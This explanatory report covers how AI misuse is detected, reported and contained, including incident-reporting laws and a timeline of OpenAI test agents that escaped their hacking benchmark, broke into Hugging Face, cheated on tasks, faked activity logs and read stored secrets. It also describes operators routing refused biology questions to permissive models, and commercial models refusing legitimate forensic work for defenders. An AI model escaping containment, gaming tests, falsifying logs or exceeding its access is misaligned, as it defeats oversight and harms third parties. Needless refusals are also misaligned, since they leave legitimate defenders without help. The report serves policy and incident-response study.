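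Operators can also divide their work among several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people using different models at different stages of an operation. The virologists' platform automatically sent biology questions that Claude was likely to refuse to a more permissive model from another company. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic warned the other companies involved, as it did in the dating case. A warning only works if the other provider acts on it, and no provider can block access to an open-weight model that runs on the operator's own computers.

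Some people use a provider's model to build tools that then run without it. One of Anthropic's customers, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the customer interrupted the design work but left the surveillance in place. Weapons engineers in Yemen had built an offline simulation toolkit before Anthropic banned them.

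People with access to a strong model can also use it to train a weaker copy. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have used large numbers of fraudulent accounts for distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could become better at dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when few of the answers concerned those subjects, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But if the finding is right, banning the accounts after the copying would not undo it, just as recalling open weights does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

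### Protecting the targets

A hospital with good backups and few exposed systems is harder to attack, whichever AI model the attacker uses. More than 150 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large banks, signed an open letter on strengthening cyber defences on 27 August 2026. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and that defenders had limited time to prepare.

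The letter asks every organisation to treat its worst security weaknesses with the urgency of a live incident. If patching a system would interrupt an essential service, the organisation should protect the system another way and check that the protection works. Security companies should help critical infrastructure operators install AI defences and confirm that fixes work. The letter asks governments to coordinate response across borders, pay for the defence of services that lack staff or money, and impose consequences on attackers. AI companies should provide funding, training and access to their models, and make their agents' actions traceable.

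TechInformed pointed out that the letter sets its signatories no deadlines, binding requirements or funding amounts, and that some signatories linked the appeal to products they already sell. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, told CPO Magazine that the proposal looked a little like “industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry’s solution”. He wanted the signatories to put in substantial money of their own, and he wanted basics such as backups and taking industrial controllers off the public internet to be paid for before anyone put AI on top of insecure systems. John Strand, who owns another security firm, liked the call to share information about attacks but asked why rich companies didn't offer it free, or protect towns that can't afford security.

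Jake Williams of IANS Research objected to the AI companies' role. Their own agents had recently escaped control, and he suspected the companies of claiming that AI attacks are inevitable instead of admitting that they had failed. The timing somewhat supports his suspicion, since OpenAI had published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in only the day before.

The signatories' interests don't make the advice wrong. Much of it is ordinary security practice, and free or subsidised help for hospitals and water companies would be useful even if AI attacks grew more slowly than the letter predicts. McFarlane's order of spending seems right, because most of his basic measures make an attack harder or limit its damage without anyone having to detect it first. That helps against attackers who can change their tools quickly. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether antivirus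 products detected its malware, and to rewrite it until they didn't. If an antivirus company takes hours to send out a signature, the malware may already have changed by then.

### How much time each harm allows

In a long campaign against several victims, responders have a separate chance to prevent irreversible harm to each one. Once a company's secrets have been copied, it is too late to prevent that theft, but banning the attacker can still protect the next company.

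| Misuse | Likely first sign | What a late response can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Complaints, unusual payments, linked accounts | Protect further victims and sometimes recover money | Losses the criminals have moved out of reach |
| Influence | Published fakes, coordinated posts | Correct the story and close false accounts | Decisions people made while they believed it |
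| Hacking | Alerts from the provider or the victim's network | Remove the intruder, change passwords and restore files | Theft of secrets |
| Biological weapon | Possibly a provider's alert, otherwise sick people | Slow the outbreak and treat patients | Deaths, and infections before anyone noticed |

If a fraud costs its victims $h$ dollars a day and somebody stops it after $T$ days, the total loss is $hT$ dollars. Responding a week late adds $7h$ dollars to that loss. This can be terrible for the victims, but the added loss is limited, and the response team learns something for the next case.

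An outbreak of a contagious disease can grow exponentially at first, like the worms of 2001 and 2003. If the number of infections doubles every $d$ days, a delay of $n$ days multiplies it by

$$2^{n/d}.$$

If infections double every four days, a twelve-day delay means eight times as many infections. Hacking can also have sudden and irreversible effects, for example if an attack stops a hospital's equipment, so the comparison is between typical cases. But society has already survived a great deal of fraud, propaganda and hacking, and most of it gives response teams many chances to practise, whereas a successful biological attack might give them only one.

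### When the first sign may be a sick patient

Someone planning a biological attack has no reason to reveal it before releasing the pathogen, and may have none afterwards. Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry, already causes natural outbreaks, so doctors might not realise that someone had released it deliberately. If the attacker uses an AI model to prepare, its provider may be the only outsider to see signs of the plan before the release.

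In a 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that worried the company, but did not allege that any of the scientists intended harm. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work could help to develop vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute. The block led investigators to the virologists' platform, which reached Claude through a service that did not store the content of requests, making the research harder to see. After the ban, Claude still gave editorial help with papers from the same research.

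In the second case, a scientist outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so the scientist used two of the weakest models Anthropic offered. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design. Safeguards in place from the start limited the damage, since the investigation came only after weeks of use.

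The other three cases show the limits of those safeguards. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The research aimed to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. The classifier let the work through. Two more scientists worked on venoms and toxins with medical uses. The classifier hardly interfered with them either, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons.

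Banning a user does little if they already have the crucial instructions. A ban might still interrupt a project that needs months of advice, and alerting the authorities could lead to a police investigation. But to stop the project this way, the provider would have to recognise the danger, identify the person behind a false address and reach an authority willing to act before the work is finished.

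Other defences can work even if nobody knows AI was involved. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and refuse suspicious orders. This hinders people who have instructions but no material. It would do less against the bird flu researcher, whose group probably had access to samples of the virus. Zaremba, describing the OpenAI Foundation's plans, wants to restrict access to equipment and materials and to detect new outbreaks earlier. He also favours defences that work against many pathogens, including protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, drugs and vaccines.

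These measures can save many lives after a release. Air filters and masks are the nearest equivalent to the automatic defences that would have been needed against Slammer, because they can start working before anyone identifies the pathogen. A vaccine designed for a new pathogen takes longer, and chikungunya still has no licensed treatment. Even a very good public health response starts only after people have been infected.

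Before releasing a model that could substantially help with a biological weapon, a provider needs to find out how much the model helps and have safeguards working from the first day, rather than count on correcting problems later. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer may have to withhold the weights or keep the dangerous ability out of the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions because it could no longer rule out that its models would give meaningful help. Those restrictions also hinder legitimate scientists, and Anthropic has only weak evidence that its models have brought anyone close to a weapon. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

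Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is to limit them to approved users and keep enough data to notice misuse. This should keep out most amateurs. It is less reassuring about state programmes, because the bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their research was basic or defensive. They would probably have passed a check of their credentials and stated intentions.

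## What counts as an AI incident, and who must be told?

Most of what the public knows about the misuse of AI comes from reports that companies chose to publish. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have now made some reports compulsory. Each law defines which events must be reported, and the definitions differ most on whether someone must be hurt before an event qualifies.

Suppose a developer is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent gets out of the test environment, enters another company's servers and looks for the answers to the test. The developer shuts it down, and nobody has been harmed. OpenAI's agents did roughly this to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

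### One escaped agent under four definitions

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a definition of an AI incident that it hoped governments would share. An incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, or it can be a violation of human rights or certain legal protections. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". The agent's escape is probably a hazard, but it would be an incident if the agent had violated someone's privacy by reading personal data. The definition has no legal force, so it does not require anyone to report incidents or hazards.

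California's law does have legal force, but it covers much less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
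2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

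The first three kinds of incident clearly exclude the harmless escape. California officials decided that the real case, the Hugging Face break-in, didn't qualify either. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

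The fourth kind fits better than this suggests, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, not all evaluations as Mission Local's description implies, and OpenAI was testing hacking. It is harder to say whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than killing 50 people, but agents that escape, attack another company and hide what they did have done most of what the law is meant to prevent, apart from the damage. A reasonable person could decide either way, and the law leaves the first decision to the developer.

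San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) traced a small change that legislators made to SB 53 on 5 September 2025, eight days before the final vote. The July draft had required companies to report the theft of model weights if it could lead to safety risks. After the change, they had to report it only if someone was injured or killed. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that the theft itself matters because whoever fully controls a model can train its safeguards away.

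The change is hard to defend. A company could lose its most capable model to criminals and owe California no report until somebody gets hurt, when the best chance to prepare has passed. Officials have a fair point that too many reports would make the serious ones easy to miss, but thefts of leading models should be rare enough to read about individually. The same law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that also covers thefts of weights that cause only property damage.

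New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that covered events giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which a spokesman for the bill's author said could include events that had not yet led to harm. The escaped agent might well have qualified. But Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only if legislators brought it closer to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk found that the final version, from March 2026, uses the same four kinds of incident as California's. New York will therefore probably not require a report of the escape either, although its regulator can write further rules.

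The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office if their general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. A chatbot whose advice contributes to one person's death could fall under this definition, but it would normally fall outside California's because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model.

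The agent's escape does not clearly meet the Act's own definition, but the code of practice for general-purpose models covers more events. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, so they would probably have to report the escape within five days. They could still object that the Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

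| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Trigger | Discovering one of the four kinds of incident | Determining, or having facts enough for a reasonable belief, that one has occurred | Becoming aware that the model was involved in a serious incident |
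| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
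| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Report of the escaped agent? | No, according to state officials | Probably not | Probably, if the company has signed the code |

Both states fine only developers with revenue above $500 million a year. For these companies, even $3 million is a very small sum, while 3% of worldwide turnover would be a serious loss. The EU could not have fined anyone when the Hugging Face break-in happened, because the Commission's power to do so began only that August. The Act has a separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That duty was due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay it.

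California's rules may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would make developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The escaped agent's conduct fits that description, but a company could do the monitoring described in the quoted passage without telling anyone about an incident. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

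*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, presents the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It notes that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If those states also copy the law's reporting threshold, they will learn little from near misses, which are the least harmful incidents to learn from. After the hearing in August, it was unclear whether even the existing duty was working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

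### Fifteen days or three

New York set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the shorter deadline as one of the law's extra protections.

An early report mainly helps people the attack hasn't reached yet. Under a 15-day rule, a government might not have heard about the 2025 espionage campaign until after Anthropic's ten-day investigation was over. A notice within 72 hours would have come while the attackers were still active, in time to warn some of the targets but not the first ones. Under either deadline, a report would come too late to help contain an attack at its source, so the provider has to do that itself.

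The people who must be told include other developers. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their own models had entered outside systems without permission. If one company's report leads others to check their logs, delaying the report also delays those checks.

The case against short deadlines is that early information is often wrong, like the estimate of how many computers the Morris worm infected. Officials may also overreact, as they arguably did when they restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic later judged minor. Fast reports are dangerous when nobody has agreed beforehand how to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

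Short deadlines could also make companies share less. A company that must report within three days will probably bring in its lawyers immediately, and they may tell engineers to write down as little as possible because reporting carries some legal risk. Both state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but California's doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it. New York's requires the office that receives the reports to consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue the company. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out these rules in detail.

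These objections are weaker because the first report doesn't have to be thorough. Both states ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A competent team can write that in an afternoon, and both states let the company amend the report later. California separately forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, so a company should not be penalized for an honest early mistake.

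The EU's code handles the problem better than California or New York does. It asks for a first report quickly, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's end. California and New York allow a company to correct its first report but don't require it to, so errors made in haste may never be corrected.

The point at which a reporting deadline starts running may matter more than its length. California counts from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it discovered nothing until it finished investigating. New York also starts counting once the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The difference matters in practice because OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, well before it told the public about the break-in. A 72-hour deadline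 with a very short form and compulsory follow-up looks better than a 15-day deadline. It would work better still if the officials who receive reports were not also building cases against the companies that send them.

### Federal rules, and a law that keeps expiring

No federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. California and New York both let their regulators accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict. After New York passed the final version of its law, the law firm Davis Polk noted that no such federal rule existed.

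The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a statement of principles committing the companies to "robust internal controls". These controls may prevent incidents, but because they are internal, an outside response team learns nothing from them.

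The same article reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI that week as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. A subpoena can obtain documents that a four-item form never would. But Bonta had to know about the break-in before he could ask about it, and he knew because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made it public.

Companies can also warn the government and one another voluntarily, and the federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them when they do. Without it, rivals might worry that sharing details of an attack would expose them to antitrust claims, and companies might worry about losing their trade secrets if they gave data to an agency. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the law exempts companies from antitrust liability for such sharing and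 from liability for monitoring their own systems. It also exempts what they share from public records requests, preserves their trade secrets and legal privilege, and limits how federal agencies can use the information.

Congress gave the law a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods. It expired on 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again briefly, then extended it to 30 September. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that a long renewal has support in both parties, but that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held it up because he wants changes to protect free speech.

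The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the cyber sharing law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that thirty-five business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep the renewal in the bill. The Senate had not yet begun debating its own version, because a vote to start debate had failed in July over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget.

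It is unclear how much would be lost if the law lapsed permanently. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse for vulnerabilities depended on it. But according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, the lapse in 2025 had little effect on sharing. That lapse is a weak test because it lasted six weeks and companies could expect Congress to restore the law soon. Their lawyers might be more cautious about sharing if the lapse were permanent.

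Even when it is in force, the law only partly suits AI. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The techniques that an escaped agent used to break into a server should qualify. A warning that a chatbot encourages delusions probably wouldn't, because it doesn't involve a threat to a computer, and a warning about a jailbreak that yields advice on pathogens is doubtful for the same reason. The House bill would add a definition of AI, but the law would still be about cybersecurity. AI companies that want to share information about other kinds of harm have no equivalent protection.

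### What incident databases count

With so few compulsory reports, researchers rely on public collections. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, whose editors group press reports under numbered incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and group news stories. AI may be causing more harm, but the rising totals in these collections are poor evidence of it. Journalists and politicians nevertheless often quote them as evidence.

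Both collections depend mainly on the press. Let $N$ be the true number of incidents in a year, $c$ the share that reaches the news, and $r$ the average number of stories about each one that does. The number of stories is then

$$S = N\,c\,r.$$

If $c$ rises from 2% to 4% because editors have become interested in AI, and $r$ rises from 3 to 4, then $S$ grows to about 2.7 times its old value even though $N$ has not changed. Grouping the stories by incident is meant to remove $r$, but it does not correct for $c$. It removes $r$ only if the editors or software doing the grouping recognise that two stories describe the same event, which is difficult when a scam or a faulty product appears in several countries under different names.

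Counts of reports are easily confused with counts of incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) put the AI Incident Database at more than 2,000 reports. A report there is typically one article, and several articles can cover the same incident, so the number of incidents was much smaller. The paper also noted that the database covered tangible harms from AI systems already in use, and did not track vulnerabilities or near misses. On those terms, the escaped agent would have been a doubtful entry in the database, as well as exempt from reporting in California.

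The cause of an AI incident is often unclear, even when it is certain that the incident happened. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute gave several reasons at NIST's workshop in May and in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026). An AI system's behaviour depends heavily on where people use it and on what data. Things can go wrong at many points, such as a data update or a retraining, and even the response to an earlier incident can cause a new one. It is also hard to tell from the outside why a model did what it did. Suppose a hospital's software for ranking emergency patients starts to overlook strokes. The model may have changed, the hospital may have started recording symptoms differently, or the nurses may have stopped double-checking. Whatever the cause, a newspaper will report that AI missed the strokes, and the incident will go into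 the database under AI.

Turri suggested borrowing from aviation, where investigators collect first-hand reports systematically and people can file them anonymously. A compulsory federal collection would allow someone to check each report, and an anonymous channel would let engineers describe failures without risking their jobs. Turri also proposed linking incidents to registers of the AI systems in use. Knowing how many systems are in use would also help show how common failures are, since ten failures are alarming among twenty systems but may not be among a million.

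California will publish figures from January 2027, but they are unlikely to help much. Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the state must release yearly totals without naming anyone. When SB 53 passed, it covered only five companies in the Bay Area. With so few companies and such a high threshold, the total could easily be zero in a year with many worrying events, and officials will struggle to describe an incident in any detail without revealing which company was involved.

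The public databases are still useful for finding out how a type of product has failed. A hospital about to buy triage software can learn this from one well-documented case.

### Harms that never become an incident

Some harms build up so gradually that there is never a particular incident to report. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot a little more each month and to friends a little less. A doctor who always has AI assistance may slowly get worse at working without it. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident. The OECD's definition allows for a series of events, but someone has to recognise the events as a series first.

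Many small errors are just as hard to see. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose for a common medicine once in every 10,000 health conversations, and has 10 million such conversations a day. It makes 1,000 mistakes daily. Most do no damage, and a person who does fall ill may never connect it with the chatbot. A tester who checks 1,000 conversations at random has only a

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

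chance, or less than 10%, of finding even one mistake. An investigator would need tens of thousands of conversations, or a way to pick out the risky ones.

CAISI held workshops on monitoring AI after its release with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring. Five cover things an operator can check fairly directly, such as whether the system still works and is secure. The sixth, large-scale impacts, covers whether the system promotes human flourishing. Participants did not know how to measure that, and found it hard to capture how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour over time. The study leaves out broad social and economic trends, where slow harms would eventually show up.

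Surveys and usage data can at least suggest the scale. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. No incident database would have counted nearly that many. The estimate came from the company's own classifier, and it can't show whether ChatGPT made these people dependent or whether people who were already isolated used it more.

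Loss of skill from using AI shows up only when someone compares people's performance before and after they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, with doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things changed at the centres over the same period, including the number of examinations, so AI may not explain the whole drop. Nothing malfunctioned, and no individual patient could have known that, a few months earlier, the doctor would have found a growth that was now missed.

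Auditors can look for problems without waiting for a complaint. In September 2026, California passed several laws on AI audits. One requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Two others create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor could pose as hundreds of lonely teenagers over several weeks to test whether a chatbot encourages them to withdraw from their families. The laws are too new to have produced results, and auditors will find only what the audit standard requires them to look for.

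Lawsuits can reveal what a company already knew. In August 2025, the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleged that the company's own moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. A complaint is one side's account, and people who sue are not representative of everyone harmed. Many cases also end in settlements that keep the evidence private. Still, such a claim is useful for designing a response system, because it suggests that early signs were detectable and that no one had the job of acting on them.

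Response teams are built to act quickly, and at that speed they can do little about such harms. To detect them, somebody has to have measured the starting point, and it is easy to miss the chance to do so. The Polish comparison was possible because the centres had recorded how many growths their doctors found before the AI arrived.

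## How did response work when AI agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful answers. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Two security teams responded, and for several days neither knew that they were working on the same incident.

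Most of the dates below come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August. Artifactory is a service that supplied the agents with software packages.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent trading messages with other agents and reaching the internet, both against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
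| 4–6 July | Agents overload Artifactory and it fails. OpenAI finds signs of intrusion, rebuilds the service and reports a flaw to its maker, JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and copy credentials, private code and some data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is behind it |
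| 19 July | OpenAI gets another alert and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their cases |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model still running and shuts it down |

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had the information it needed well before the break-in, but the people who had it did not pass it to those who could act on it. In late May, one team saw the agents' messages, which were the start of the same behaviour. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

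The decision on 27 June is the easiest to criticise in hindsight, but it was probably an easy mistake to make. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so staff who trace an alarm to one have an innocent explanation for it. The explanation was true in the sense that no outsider had broken in.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July were quick and competent by the standards of ordinary security. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, kept its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and brought a rebuilt service online in under six hours. But responders usually also remove the intruder before they reopen a system. Here the intruders were agents in OpenAI's own test runs, which it restarted the next day. The agents soon got out through a different flaw in the same product and set up a new message board.

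### How long each step took

OpenAI's report gives many events to the minute, so the main delays are easy to calculate.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June to the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data | 14 days |
| Rebuilt Artifactory online to agents back on the internet | 47 hours |
| Agents back on the internet to the first leak | 76.5 hours |
| First leak to OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
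| That alert to OpenAI beginning to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| That alert to the shutdown of the last version found | 10 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's | 5 days |

A response succeeds if noticing, deciding and containing take less time than the response window. Suppose the window opened when the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and closed with the first leak. On 19 July OpenAI started stopping tests within six hours and had blocked new ones by the next day, so a full day is a fair allowance for deciding and containing. That leaves, for noticing,

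$$t_n < 76.5 - 24 = 52.5 \text{ hours}.$$

OpenAI's response took eleven and a half days. The Slammer worm spread too fast for people to intervene, but here a team working at human speed could have prevented the break-in if it had noticed the problem within two days, or if it had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them stopped.

On the afternoon of Sunday 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first shutdowns. That is a respectable time for a security team on a Sunday, but it was long enough for the agents to do some of their most serious damage to OpenAI. They read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and gained full control of a group of research servers.

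The last version of the model took ten days to find because OpenAI had missed it when reporting on 23 July that the whole family was shut down. Server owners made the same kind of mistake after Heartbleed, when they patched only the machines they remembered.

### The parts that worked

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner than OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its anomaly detection uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of these signals exposed the attack. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. This suggests a delay of about two days. The company then changed its alerting so that serious alerts would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend had probably slowed its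 response.

The rest of Hugging Face's response followed standard practice. It closed the flaws the agents had used, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the breach to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other companies download. It also used AI agents to analyse the log of the attackers' actions, and estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's later forensic report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute for four and a half days.

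Replacing the credentials unexpectedly helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect their investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two teams realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

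This was quick, but the companies had already been in contact. OpenAI had written to Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, as a customer asking whether its data was safe. At that point OpenAI's agents were still running and attacking OpenAI's internal network. Hugging Face didn't know whom to call because it didn't know whose model had attacked it, and OpenAI didn't suspect that its own model was responsible.

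OpenAI also had to find and notify others. Its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026), as updated on 28 July, reports that agents had used credentials exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services. Coordinated disclosure with JFrog worked normally, although the flaws had been found by the intruding models instead of by security researchers. OpenAI reported the flaws, and the two companies tested the patches together.

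Security practitioners disagree somewhat about what was new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating anything that runs code and monitoring the accounts that machines use. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, agrees that replacing credentials and rebuilding servers worked, but argues that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. Both can be right, since the old measures worked well for the cleanup at Hugging Face but had failed to contain the agents at OpenAI.

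OpenAI's failures were mostly in steps that security teams take for granted. A team that finds an intruder in its network knows it has an incident, but OpenAI's staff found their own test agents somewhere they shouldn't have been and had no agreed rule on whether this counted as one, who had to be told or who could stop the test. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident.

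### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests. An investigator has to show the model real attack commands and malicious code, and a classifier can't easily tell that from an attacker asking for help. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, and Hugging Face reported that they "refused a large part of that work".

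The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Safeguards had not stopped the attacking agents in the same way, because OpenAI had turned off many of them to measure its models' full abilities.

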